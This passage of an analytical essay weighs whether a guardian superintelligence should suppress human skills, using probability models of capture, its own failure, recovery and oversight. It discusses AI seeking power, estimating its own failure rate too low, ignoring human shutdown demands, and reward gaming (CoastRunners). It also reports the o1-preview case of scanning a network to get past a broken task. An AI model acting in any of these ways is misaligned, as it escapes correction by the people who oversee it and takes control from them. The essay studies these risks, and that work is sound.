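Bostrom's main suggestion is structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to surveillance that works very well for its official purpose and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He leaves open how likely this is in practice.

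The protection this gives depends on how many parties must agree. Suppose five people hold keys to the guardian. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders can operate the system | Chance that too few keyholders are available |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | Practically zero |
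| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

The calculation that favors requiring three keys assumes that the keyholders are independent. If there is a 2 percent chance that one political movement wins over or replaces all of them, the risk of capture is at least 2 percent however many keys are required. To be independent, the keyholders would have to answer to different institutions with some power of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, but a guardian designed to have no rivals could hardly allow this.

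Keyholders also have to understand what they are approving. If the guardian asks them to ban a branch of chemistry, they need chemists who can tell them whether the danger is real. If it has already suppressed chemistry, they have no independent way to check its claim. They also need a way to enforce a refusal. If the guardian or its captors ignored one, the keyholders would need help from people who could shut the guardian down. Structured transparency depends on capable people outside the system, so it works much better with surveillance than with suppression.

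Bostrom mentions other ways a careful project could go wrong. Someone might subvert it during construction, or its flaws might show up only after years of normal operation. Even if the system worked perfectly, it might lead other governments to build copies without the safeguards. A single worldwide guardian could prevent the copies, but there would be no comparable system elsewhere to expose its flaws.

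He also replies that a risky project does not necessarily add to the total risk of totalitarianism. If well-intentioned people build a surveillance system in calm times, they may prevent less scrupulous people from building a worse one during a crisis. People seem to make worse decisions in a hurry. Robert F. Kennedy wrote of the Cuban missile crisis that the president's advisers would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide.

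Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a crisis will lead governments to build a hasty system, and a 40 percent chance that such a system becomes a tyranny. The total risk of tyranny is 12 percent, so a careful system with a 10 percent risk would be safer. But a crisis might also lead governments to strip the safeguards from the careful system. If that happened in half of all crises, and the result was as dangerous as a hasty system, the total risk would rise to about 15 percent. Building the careful system would then have made tyranny more likely, because it gave frightened governments an existing system to alter.

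Even where Bostrom's reply succeeds, it supports only the surveillance. A guardian that watched for attacks but left everyone's education alone would be just as good at preventing a hastily built system of control, and people would have a better chance of recovering if the guardian went wrong.

Bostrom's last reply is that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting. This is hard to dispute in principle if the alternative is a good chance that someone destroys civilization. Suppose that over a century, surveillance and interdiction cut the risk of devastation from 20 percent to 5 percent but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1 percent to 6 percent. Since the first risk falls by 15 points and the second rises by 5, the trade is worth making unless permanent tyranny is more than three times as bad as devastation. It might be, because devastation in his sense can leave 85 percent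 of humanity alive and able to rebuild, whereas a permanent tyranny would affect every later generation.

The case for suppressing human capability has to rest on what suppression adds to surveillance and interdiction. If it lowered the risk of devastation from 5 percent to 4 percent but raised the risk of permanent tyranny from 6 percent to 9 percent, it would be worthwhile only if devastation were more than three times as bad as tyranny. The actual figures could be quite different, but someone who accepts surveillance and interdiction need not accept suppression as well.

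### The Ye Wenjie effect

The dangers discussed so far come from the people who control the system. Ćirković argues that control can also create the attackers it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and the authorities send her to a labor brigade. The army later recruits her for a secret radio base because of her talent. When a message from another planet warns humanity not to reply, she replies and invites the aliens to invade Earth. She then kills to protect her secret and becomes a leader of a terrorist movement that supports the invasion.

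Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Some people adopt the regime's contempt for life, which he illustrates with the Spanish Falangist motto "Long live death". Others become so disillusioned by their suffering that they come to hate humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance gradually brings totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalizes more people, and governments respond with more surveillance.

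His evidence is thin. He relies on a novel and on scholars writing about the destructive side of totalitarian ideology, and he doesn't estimate how many people are radicalized this way. In the same novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo was founded in democratic Japan, and millions of people have lived under brutal regimes without wanting to destroy the world. Still, even a rare effect could matter. If only one person in a million belongs to the residual, repression could double it by radicalizing one more in every million.

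Ćirković recommends deradicalization and policies that limit totalitarian movements. He hopes that people who turned against the world because they opposed a tyranny will be easier to win back, since their opposition suggests they still have moral standards. He accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the High-tech Panopticon, and he does not accuse Bostrom of favoring tyranny.

A defender of suppression can reply that what people want matters less if they can't act on it. If suppression leaves one person in a hundred with the capability but makes those people ten times as likely to attack, the number of attackers still falls to a tenth. Resentment would have to make them a hundred times as likely to attack to cancel the benefit.

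The answer fails if the attack needs little skill. Closing every biology course wouldn't stop someone who wants to set off an easy nuke. If the guardian's restrictions made ten times as many people want to use one, there would be ten times as many attackers.

Suppression may also fail for a long time after it begins, because people don't forget what they know when a university closes. Suppose resentment immediately makes skilled people five times as likely to attack, and the number of skilled people then halves every 20 years as they retire and die. There would be more potential attackers than before for about 46 years. The guardian would need to be very good at stopping attacks throughout that period, and if it were, it would have much less reason to suppress anyone's skills. It could shorten the period by detaining or killing the people who already had the skills, but that would do little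 to reduce the resentment.

The hardest cases are the people the guardian exempts from its restrictions. In *The Three-Body Problem*, the regime that destroyed Ye's family still needed astrophysicists, so it gave her access to one of the most powerful transmitters on Earth. A guardian that kept a few human specialists to inspect it, or keyholders to authorize its actions, would be giving dangerous abilities to people who might come to hate what it was doing. If it kept none, no embittered insider could turn it against humanity, but nobody could find out if someone else had already done so.

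## What if the guardian misjudges its own chance of failing?

A guardian AI can fail even if nobody captures it. It might break down, pursue a goal that its designers got slightly wrong, or make one catastrophic mistake. Under Premise 6 of the argument for suppression, these failures are too unlikely to matter, but that estimate would come mostly from the guardian. If the estimate is too low, the guardian could make people less safe even if it cares only about their safety.

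### The break-even point

Let c stand for the level of human capability. If the guardian can deal with natural hazards, as premise 5 assumes, the total risk is roughly

H(c) + q × L(c)

H(c), the M of the original sum, is the chance that humans cause a catastrophe the guardian does not stop. It rises with the number of capable people. The guardian fails with probability q, and L(c) is the chance that humanity then does not recover. L(c) depends on recovery capacity, which is humanity's ability to survive and rebuild after the guardian fails. Recovery capacity is high when people can farm, repair a power grid and make medicines without the guardian.

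Suppose, for illustration, that suppression cuts H from 1 percent to 0.01 percent per century but raises L from 30 percent to 95 percent per century.

| Chance of guardian failure (q) | Total risk without suppression | Total risk with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 7% | 19% |

Suppression removes 0.99 percentage points of human-caused risk and adds 65 points to L, so it reduces the overall risk only if q is below 0.99/65, or about 1.5 percent. A guardian that put its own q at 0.1 percent would conclude that suppression made people ten times safer. If the true figure was 5 percent, suppression would have nearly doubled the risk.

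The greater the danger from people (H), the higher the guardian's chance of failing (q) can be while suppression is still justified. If H started at 10 percent and suppression again removed 99 percent of it, the guardian could have a 15 percent chance of failing and still be right to suppress. If H started at 0.1 percent, the guardian would be right to suppress only if q were below about 0.15 percent.

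The example favors suppression in one respect, because H counts every catastrophe while L counts only failures from which humanity never recovers. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at a level most people would survive. He also mentions a stronger version of his hypothesis, in which the default outcome is existential catastrophe. Suppose a capable humanity would recover from 70 percent of the catastrophes it caused, and a suppressed humanity from 5 percent. If the guardian counted only permanent losses, suppression would be the better choice only if q was below about 0.45 percent.

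In another respect, the example may be unfair to suppression. If the guardian's machines simply stop, capable people could probably get farms and hospitals running again, while people without skills might starve. L might then be 10 percent for capable people and 90 percent for unskilled people, which puts the break-even point at about 1.2 percent. But if the guardian pursues the wrong goal and resists correction, even very capable people would probably lose to a superintelligence with worldwide power. If L is 90 percent for capable people and 99 percent for unskilled people, the break-even point rises to 11 percent. Expecting a failed guardian to be unbeatable therefore weakens the case against suppression, but it greatly strengthens the case against building the guardian in the first place.

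### Why a reliable guardian makes recovery harder

So far q and L have been separate numbers, but a low q may raise L. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim adds a fifth danger to Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. Civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball, because harmless inventions accumulate into systems that depend on each other too closely. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

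In the simplest model, a system needs all of its N components, and each fails independently with probability F. The chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F)^N

If a system needs all 100 of its components, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing, the system has a 9.5 percent chance of failing. Manheim compares the old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern farm that needs satellites, chip factories and remote servers. The old farmer could often borrow from a neighbor, but the modern farmer may be unable to run the irrigation if the servers go down. Nor can the modern farmer easily return to the old methods, because people have thrown out the equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have left.

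Some of these dependencies are hard to see. Carmakers believed they had spread their supply risks, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

Manheim gives three conditions for this kind of fragility to end in collapse:

1. People have no simpler system to fall back on.
2. Failures are so rare that people build systems far too complex to maintain or replace before one happens.
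3. A failure spreads from one system to the next, or many systems share a single point of failure.

A guardian that ran the farms, hospitals and power stations of a suppressed population would meet all three conditions. The second is the least obvious. Manheim argues that moderate spending on safety can make a collapse worse, because failures become less frequent but the systems have grown more complex and interdependent by the time one occurs. If the guardian broke down for a week every ten years, people would keep stores of food and remember how to manage without it, but after 400 years of perfect operation nobody would have any practice.

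The guardian could shut down its services in one region at a time so that people could practice living without it. But they would need skills to get through each shutdown, so the guardian could not suppress those skills.

The guardian's designers would presumably build backups too. Manheim points out that engineers usually back up a system with a nearly identical one, whereas in an ecosystem many different species can fill the same niche. A hundred copies of the guardian would be good protection against a data center fire, but they would all share any flaw in the guardian's goal. People who can manage without the guardian are a different kind of backup because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

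The fragile world hypothesis counts both for and against suppression. Manheim thinks restricting technological development could plausibly reduce the danger, but better policing would not, because a collapse can happen without anyone intending it. A guardian might limit people to simple technology that they ran themselves. If the guardian then broke down, villagers who grew their own food might hardly be affected.

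So H and L depend on which skills people have as well as how many. Farming, carpentry and sanitation are very useful for recovery but give people almost no means of mass destruction. If the guardian suppressed only virus engineering, L would rise far less than in the example. But simple farming probably could not feed eight billion people, and villagers could not repair or stop a guardian that had gone wrong.

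### A guardian that lasts forever

A small chance of failure adds up if the guardian is permanent. At 0.1 percent per century, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 centuries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000

or about 63 percent. The designers of a permanent guardian should therefore expect it to fail eventually and plan for what happens to people afterwards.

The danger from people adds up in the same way. If H stays at 1 percent per century, a human-caused catastrophe is almost certain within 1,000 centuries. So if both risks last forever, their permanence isn't a reason to leave people capable.

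The misjudgment matters if the danger from people is temporary. Suppose that after two centuries someone finds a defense that reduces H to zero, and that the true value of q is 0.1 percent. People who kept their capability would have run a total risk of about 2 percent by then, and would run only 0.03 percent in each later century. Suppression would carry a risk of about 0.1 percent in every century, so after about 27 centuries its total risk would be higher. A guardian that knew its own q would lift the ban once the defense was ready, but one that believed it could not fail would see no safety benefit in lifting it.

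### What a low estimate is worth

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate of a catastrophic risk can be misleading even when the experts behind it are careful and honest. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To get the actual probability, one also has to allow for the chance that it is not:

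P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the analysis is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw. If the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening when the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

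One in a thousand is an optimistic figure for flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats it from within.
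- The model may leave out something important, even though the theory is adequate.
- The calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the chance of producing a dangerous particle of strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Bostrom and Max Tegmark pointed this out and corrected it after the collider had been running for five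 years.

Some claims of safety are far more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Any argument made by people is probably too unreliable to justify a number that small.

The same formula applies to a guardian that estimates its own q. Suppose its analysis gives 0.1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and that q is really 20 percent. The corrected figure is

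(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.1%

The corrected figure is above the break-even point of 1.5 percent, which reverses the decision. Total risk is about 2.0 percent with suppression and 1.6 percent without it. Even a chance of about 7 percent that the analysis is wrong would be enough to reverse the decision. But if q were only 5 percent when the analysis is flawed, the corrected figure would be about 0.6 percent and suppression would still look better.

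Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that the true risk could just as easily be lower than the estimate. They agree that this holds in general, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error nearly always raises it. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply wouldn't help the guardian, because a machine that controls the world's food and medicine could cause a catastrophe in obvious ways.

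"Probing the Improbable" also argues that estimates can still be useful, because independent arguments reduce the chance of error. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers, and each later layer covered the possibility that the earlier ones were wrong. If two independent analyses of the guardian each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. The corrected q would then be about 0.3 percent, and suppression would again seem worthwhile. The guardian's case for suppression therefore depends heavily on whether anyone else can check its work.

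### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a clear example of a model that left something out. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

Ord and colleagues give the prediction as 4 to 8 megatons, so the designers had allowed for some uncertainty, but the result was nearly twice their upper limit. The lithium isotope they had discounted supplied most of the energy. A range calculated from a model can't cover something the model omits. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to the lithium fuel, though the National Security Archive notes that the full explanation is still classified.

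The fallout made people on nearby islands seriously ill, and the United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of its own personnel. The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Fukuryu Maru, which had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. One crew member died that September. US commanders then made the danger area ten times larger.

The US government also misjudged what had gone wrong. It blamed a shift in the wind for spreading the fallout, but a much later government report found that the nature of the explosion had dumped the fallout nearby. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a press conference that the National Security Archive calls generally misleading. The world learned of the accident because the fishing boat returned to Japan, where doctors examined the crew and information about the composition of the fallout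 reached the press. If someone had suppressed nuclear physics and radiation medicine everywhere outside the US weapons program, those doctors could not have told what was wrong with the fishermen.

The prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5. An error of that size would not reverse the guardian's decision in the example, since its estimate of 0.1 percent could be 15 times too low before suppression became the worse policy. But the Los Alamos designers were predicting a physical quantity from well-tested theory, which is much easier than calculating the chance that a new kind of mind will fail over a century.

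### Why the guardian is a poor judge of itself

An independent expert who assesses a collider may make mistakes, but the collider does not influence the expert's judgment. When a guardian assesses itself, the flaw that makes it fail can also distort the assessment. Suppose its designers wanted it to protect people but accidentally gave it the goal of keeping the number of recorded deaths low. However skilled it is at checking its performance, it will count recorded deaths and conclude that all is well, even if it is failing to protect people.

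Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, similarly argues that institutions find it hard to detect their own decay, and that greater intelligence does not solve the problem if the decay affects the goal itself. Ord and colleagues also warn of expectation bias, the tendency to arrive at the answer one wants. A low q would justify the guardian's continued power, so a guardian that valued that power at all would have a motive to estimate q as low.

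People outside the guardian could correct for its misjudgment, but only if they understood enough. Rost considers a much milder arrangement, in which a superintelligence has authority over a limited area, such as monitoring existential risks. Humans can override it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, but still finds structural failures on four of six tests drawn mainly from political theory. For example, the system would be a single point of failure, and its superior performance would create constant pressure to widen its mandate.

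Rost observes that the checks on an agent can fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its officials and eventually replace them, because these checks work separately. If the overseers are far less capable than the agent, all three checks fail, because the overseers can't follow its explanations, evaluate its answers or tell when to replace it.

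Adding more checks then does not help, just as adding keyholders does not help if they all belong to one political movement. If there is a 20 percent chance that the overseers can't evaluate the guardian at all, they will miss at least 20 percent of failures, however many checks they have. In Rost's case, they can't evaluate the machine because it is so much more capable than people. Suppression would widen that gap by making people less capable.

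Rost admits that some of these problems may be solvable. Better tools might let people inspect a superintelligence's reasoning if it is only hidden from them, but tools won't be enough if the reasoning is beyond human understanding. Either way, people would need training to use the tools, and computer science is one of the first subjects a cautious guardian might restrict.

The guardian's behavior would not reveal much about its motives either. Many AI safety researchers expect very different goals to lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Rost cites a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, the best way to pursue a goal tends to involve gaining and keeping power. A guardian might take away people's ability to build weapons or hack its computers whether it wanted to protect people or only itself.

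A careful guardian should therefore be suspicious when its own reasoning favors suppression. Suppose, to use invented figures, it initially sees a 5 percent chance that its goal is flawed in a way that makes it seek power. If a power-seeking guardian would always favor suppression, and a sound one would do so 30 percent of the time, then favoring suppression should raise its estimate to about 15 percent. If a sound guardian would also always favor suppression, favoring it would be no evidence about the guardian's goal.

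A guardian that underestimated q would be more likely to suppress human capability and also less likely to listen when people objected. Suppose that people would demand a shutdown in 90 percent of real failures and in 1 percent of cases where nothing was wrong. A guardian that put its q at 0.1 percent would calculate that a demand had only an 8 percent chance of being justified, and it might well ignore it. With the corrected q of 2.1 percent, the chance would be 66 percent.

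### Could the designers guarantee a low q?

If the guardian can't be trusted to assess itself, its designers might be able to establish before launch that it is safe. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection matters most here, because they think building a safe nanny AI would require solving nearly all the safety problems of a superintelligence.

If the designers have not solved those problems, they have no good reason to believe that q is below 1.5 percent. If they have solved them, q may be very low, but they could also trust the guardian with more ways of protecting people. Suppose better interdiction and defenses brought H down to 0.1 percent while people kept all their skills. Suppression could then lower H by only 0.09 percentage points, and it would be worthwhile only if q was below about 0.14 percent. The knowledge that makes a guardian trustworthy may therefore also make suppression less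 useful.

The objection is a judgment about how hard the problems are and doesn't include a figure for q. Designers might also face an emergency in which they could build a fairly reliable guardian but had no time to improve its defenses. The case for suppression would then be stronger, at least until they had more time.

Another way to limit the damage is corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown even if it could resist. People could then repair a guardian with a flawed goal before the failure became permanent. Rost sees three ways a superintelligence could be corrigible. It might value being correctable, but ensuring that it does is part of the original safety problem. Its designers might build constraints it could not escape, however intelligent it was, but nobody has shown how. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, but then it is not the superintelligence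 that the proposal requires. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence might decide for itself that accepting correction was wise.

Corrigibility also depends on people who can tell when a correction is necessary and know how to make it. A perfectly obedient guardian could still cause a catastrophe if nobody noticed its mistake.

### What has happened with real systems

Two older examples show that real AI systems can follow a flawed goal or do something their testers did not expect. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for its score, expecting this to teach it to finish the race. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the AI scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet its average score was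 about 20 percent higher than human players'.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1-preview, the safety report published with the model, describes a surprising result from a hacking exercise. When a bug kept the target computer from starting, the model scanned the network, found a misconfigured management system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. OpenAI considered the behavior harmless but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its original task proved impossible.

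Neither system had worldwide power or the task of protecting humanity, so nobody can derive a value of q for a future superintelligence from these cases. They do show that developers can overlook a flaw in a goal or in the setup of a test. In both cases, people who understood the system noticed the problem.

### Could a superintelligence judge the risk better than people?

A defender of suppression could reply that most of the errors described here are human ones. A superintelligence would rarely confuse units or forget a term in an equation, and it could compare thousands of models where a human team compares three. It might also correct for expectation bias. An estimate of 10 percent for the chance that its analysis is wrong could therefore be much too high.

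This is plausible in fields where the guardian gets frequent feedback. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 10 percent happen about 10 percent of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts. The guardian could show that it was well calibrated about the weather or the results of drug trials, but its own catastrophic failure is rare, and people might not survive to record it. The guardian would need about 3,000 centuries without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate was no higher than 0.1 percent per century.

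Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk analysis indirectly, by checking whether it also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. If the guardian predicted ten minor errors a year and engineers found 300, they would have good reason to doubt its estimate of major ones. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real. Both methods work best if the people checking don't depend on the guardian for their knowledge.

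A stronger reply is that model error applies to H as well. Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, so an estimate of 1 percent per century could easily be too low. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis behind that estimate is wrong and that H without suppression is really 20 percent, which makes the corrected H 2.9 percent. With the corrected q of 2.1 percent as well, total risk is about 3.5 percent without suppression and 2.0 percent with it, which reverses the decision again.

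This reply shows that doubt about the guardian's reliability is not enough to defeat the argument for suppression, because it also has to be compared with doubt about how dangerous people are. The guardian's estimate of H under suppression could be wrong too, for example if people kept forbidden skills in secret. If there were a 10 percent chance that the true figure was 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent, total risk with suppression would rise to about 2.3 percent, which is still lower than the risk without suppression.

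The guardian would find it harder to correct an underestimate of its own chance of failing than an underestimate of the danger from people. It may see failed plots and near misses that show people are more dangerous than it thought, and it can then tighten restrictions, unless a dangerous discovery comes too suddenly. But the first clear evidence that it misjudged its own chance of failing may be the failure itself, and by then it may be unable to teach people what they need to know.

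## Does the conclusion depend on what the guardian is told to protect?

A guardian that judged its own reliability perfectly could still take away people's skills if those skills had no value under its goal. Premise 2 assumes such a goal, but the guardian's designers could define protecting humanity in several other ways. The table compares four goals, assuming premises 1, 3, 4 and 6 hold.

| Guardian's goal | Suppression that also stops research | Suppression while the guardian does the research |
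|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths from catastrophe | Follows, unless natural hazards then kill more people than it saves | Follows |
| Lowest probability of extinction | Follows for skills that could kill everyone | Follows for the same skills |
| Lowest existential risk | Allowed only as a temporary measure | Follows, if the guardian's own achievements count |
| Human welfare, with weight on autonomy | Limited to very dangerous skills that few people would miss | Limited in much the same way |

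### Deaths, extinction and lost potential

If the guardian counts only deaths from catastrophe, nothing in its goal weighs against suppressing human capability. The goal could also lead it to discourage births, which its designers never intended, because a catastrophe would kill about half as many people if only half as many were alive.

The result changes if the guardian counts every death. About 60 million people die each year, so ordinary deaths reach 1.2 billion, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, every 20 years. With a 1 percent chance per century of a catastrophe that killed 1.2 billion people, the expected toll would be 12 million deaths per century. If suppression delayed treatments that could prevent a quarter of all deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 15 million more deaths.

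These are the costs of delay in what Bostrom calls a bleeding world. He gives five examples of conditions that could make delay so costly:

1. The evaluator cares a lot about people alive today, who are dying of causes such as old age and losing the chance of much better lives.
2. The evaluator cares a lot about present suffering that more advanced technology could prevent.
3. Something people do not control, such as natural disasters, has a substantial chance of destroying civilization before it fulfills its technological potential.
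4. Physics that nobody yet understands well would let people start fast-growing processes of value creation, such as making new universes full of happy inhabitants, and the evaluator cares about the scale.
5. Other superintelligences that can affect what the evaluator cares about want humanity to make some advance soon, and will value it much less later.

Four of these conditions depend partly on what the evaluator cares about, so the same world can be bleeding under one goal but not another. A guardian that counts only catastrophic deaths would ignore the first two.

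Far fewer dangers could cause extinction than could devastate civilization. Easy nukes could devastate civilization, but many people outside the cities would probably survive, so a guardian told only to prevent extinction would have much less reason to suppress the skill of making them. It would concentrate on suppressing skills such as designing a pathogen that could kill everyone. It could also prepare for its own failure by keeping a few isolated communities able to live without it. That would help the species survive but leave nearly everyone else dependent on the guardian.

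A halt to research would leave natural hazards such as meteor strikes in place. But Bostrom thinks technology is plausibly the greater danger, more clearly so for existential catastrophes than for devastation. Suppose that in each century people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and natural hazards have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over ten centuries, a halt that removed only the human danger would leave a risk of about 0.1 percent, compared with about 1 percent if research continued. With these numbers, natural hazards don't defeat the argument for a halt.

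A guardian that minimizes existential risk could not accept permanent stagnation, but it could accept a very long pause. If humanity's potential would last a million years, a pause of a thousand years would use up only 0.1 percent of it. The guardian would impose that pause to lower existential risk by one percentage point, even though dozens of generations would live and die under the restrictions.

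Bostrom's definition also has a loophole, because it refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which arguably includes a guardian AI. The AI could close every human laboratory, explore the galaxy on its own and conclude that no potential had been lost. Telling a guardian to value progress therefore does not by itself protect human researchers.

### How much is autonomy worth?

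Designers could protect people's skills more directly by giving autonomy its own weight in the guardian's goals. Suppose suppression would cut the chance of devastation during a person's lifetime from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and devastation would kill 15 percent of humanity. Suppression would then lower each person's chance of being killed by about 0.15 percentage points. Leaving aside survivors' suffering, it would be worthwhile only if the lost capability was worth less than about 0.15 percent of a person's life. Most people would probably value the chance to learn a profession or understand the world far more than that.

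But a large enough expected loss can outweigh any finite weight on autonomy. If devastation were 80 percent likely and would kill half of humanity, the guardian would suppress human capability unless each person's autonomy were worth at least 40 percent of a life.

The weight also makes the guardian distinguish between skills. Almost nobody would miss the ability to engineer a pandemic virus, but a ban on all biology would affect millions of students, doctors and farmers. However, much depends on how the guardian measures autonomy. If it simply asked people whether they felt free, it could get them to say yes by raising children who never wanted to study biology.

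### Goertzel's restraints

Goertzel included several restraints to keep his AI Nanny's power temporary and acceptable. One requires the nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This limits how long the nanny can rule, but people might never get their skills back, because control passes to another AI. Goertzel expects people to spend the 200 years working out what should come next, which would be hard if the nanny had suppressed the sciences they needed. The handover could also conflict with the nanny's order to block technologies that threaten its other goals, since a more intelligent AI is an obvious example.

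The inhibition against actions that most people would oppose should prevent the nanny from suddenly closing every university. But people do not vote on its actions, so the nanny has to predict what they would think. The inhibition also does little to protect minorities. If each of a hundred bans affected a different 1 percent of the population, a majority might never oppose any of them, although everyone would have lost something by the end. After an attack that destroyed several cities, a majority might even demand the bans.

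The nanny must also be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals, though Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret this instruction too.

Goertzel responds to the worry that such a machine would become a selfish dictator by saying that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. Even if he is right, this does not address the argument for suppression, in which the guardian takes away people's skills because it is faithfully pursuing the goal it was given.

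### An AI that rewards human power

A more radical change would be to make human power the goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that does not try to learn what people want. It tries to increase the number of different goals they could achieve if they wanted to. For each person it calculates

X = the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability of achieving the goal)²

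X is 2 for someone who can choose between two certain outcomes, but 1 for someone who can only choose between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in all, because squaring the probabilities favors reliable choices. Leaving aside an adjustment for changes over time, the AI then tries to minimize the sum of 1/X across all people. Raising one person's X from 1 to 2 reduces that sum by 0.5, while raising another's from 100 to 101 reduces it by only about 0.0001, so the AI has a strong reason to help the least powerful.

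This also protects a person's last choice to some extent. Reducing someone's X from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the sum. A gain to one other person who already has two choices can't offset that, but gains to several people can. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive how strongly the AI's objective must penalize inequality to rule out such trades. For eight billion people, their formula implies raising 1/X to roughly the 33rd power.

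The 2025 paper includes a small test in a simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from a goal that the AI did not know about. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid had only one simulated person, so the test does not show how the AI would act when people might harm each other.

Power in this sense includes whatever people can achieve with the AI's help, so it differs from human capability. A patient who can get any medicine by asking the guardian may score higher than a doctor who has to make it. The guardian could therefore increase people's measured power while they lost every skill they had. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working or start acting against people. It would then have a reason to preserve people's ability to recover, but that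 reason would be weak if its designers set the chance too low.

Another of their examples shows how people could fall behind an AI that doesn't intend to suppress them. The AI opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands those over and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box. People gain power each time, but the AI gains more. A guardian that did humanity's research could leave people behind in the same way.

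If some of the switches could destroy the world, the AI would eventually stop opening boxes, because it accounts for the chance of pressing one by mistake. So a guardian with this goal might restrain its own research as well as other people's.

### Would it still restrict destructive power?

A guardian that rewards human power would still have reasons to restrict some skills, because one person's power can end another's. Heitzig and Potham analyze a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Owning the pill gives a person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. In their example, the person can achieve about 100 goals and the AI values each step 1 percent less than the one before. The AI provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is less than about one in a million.

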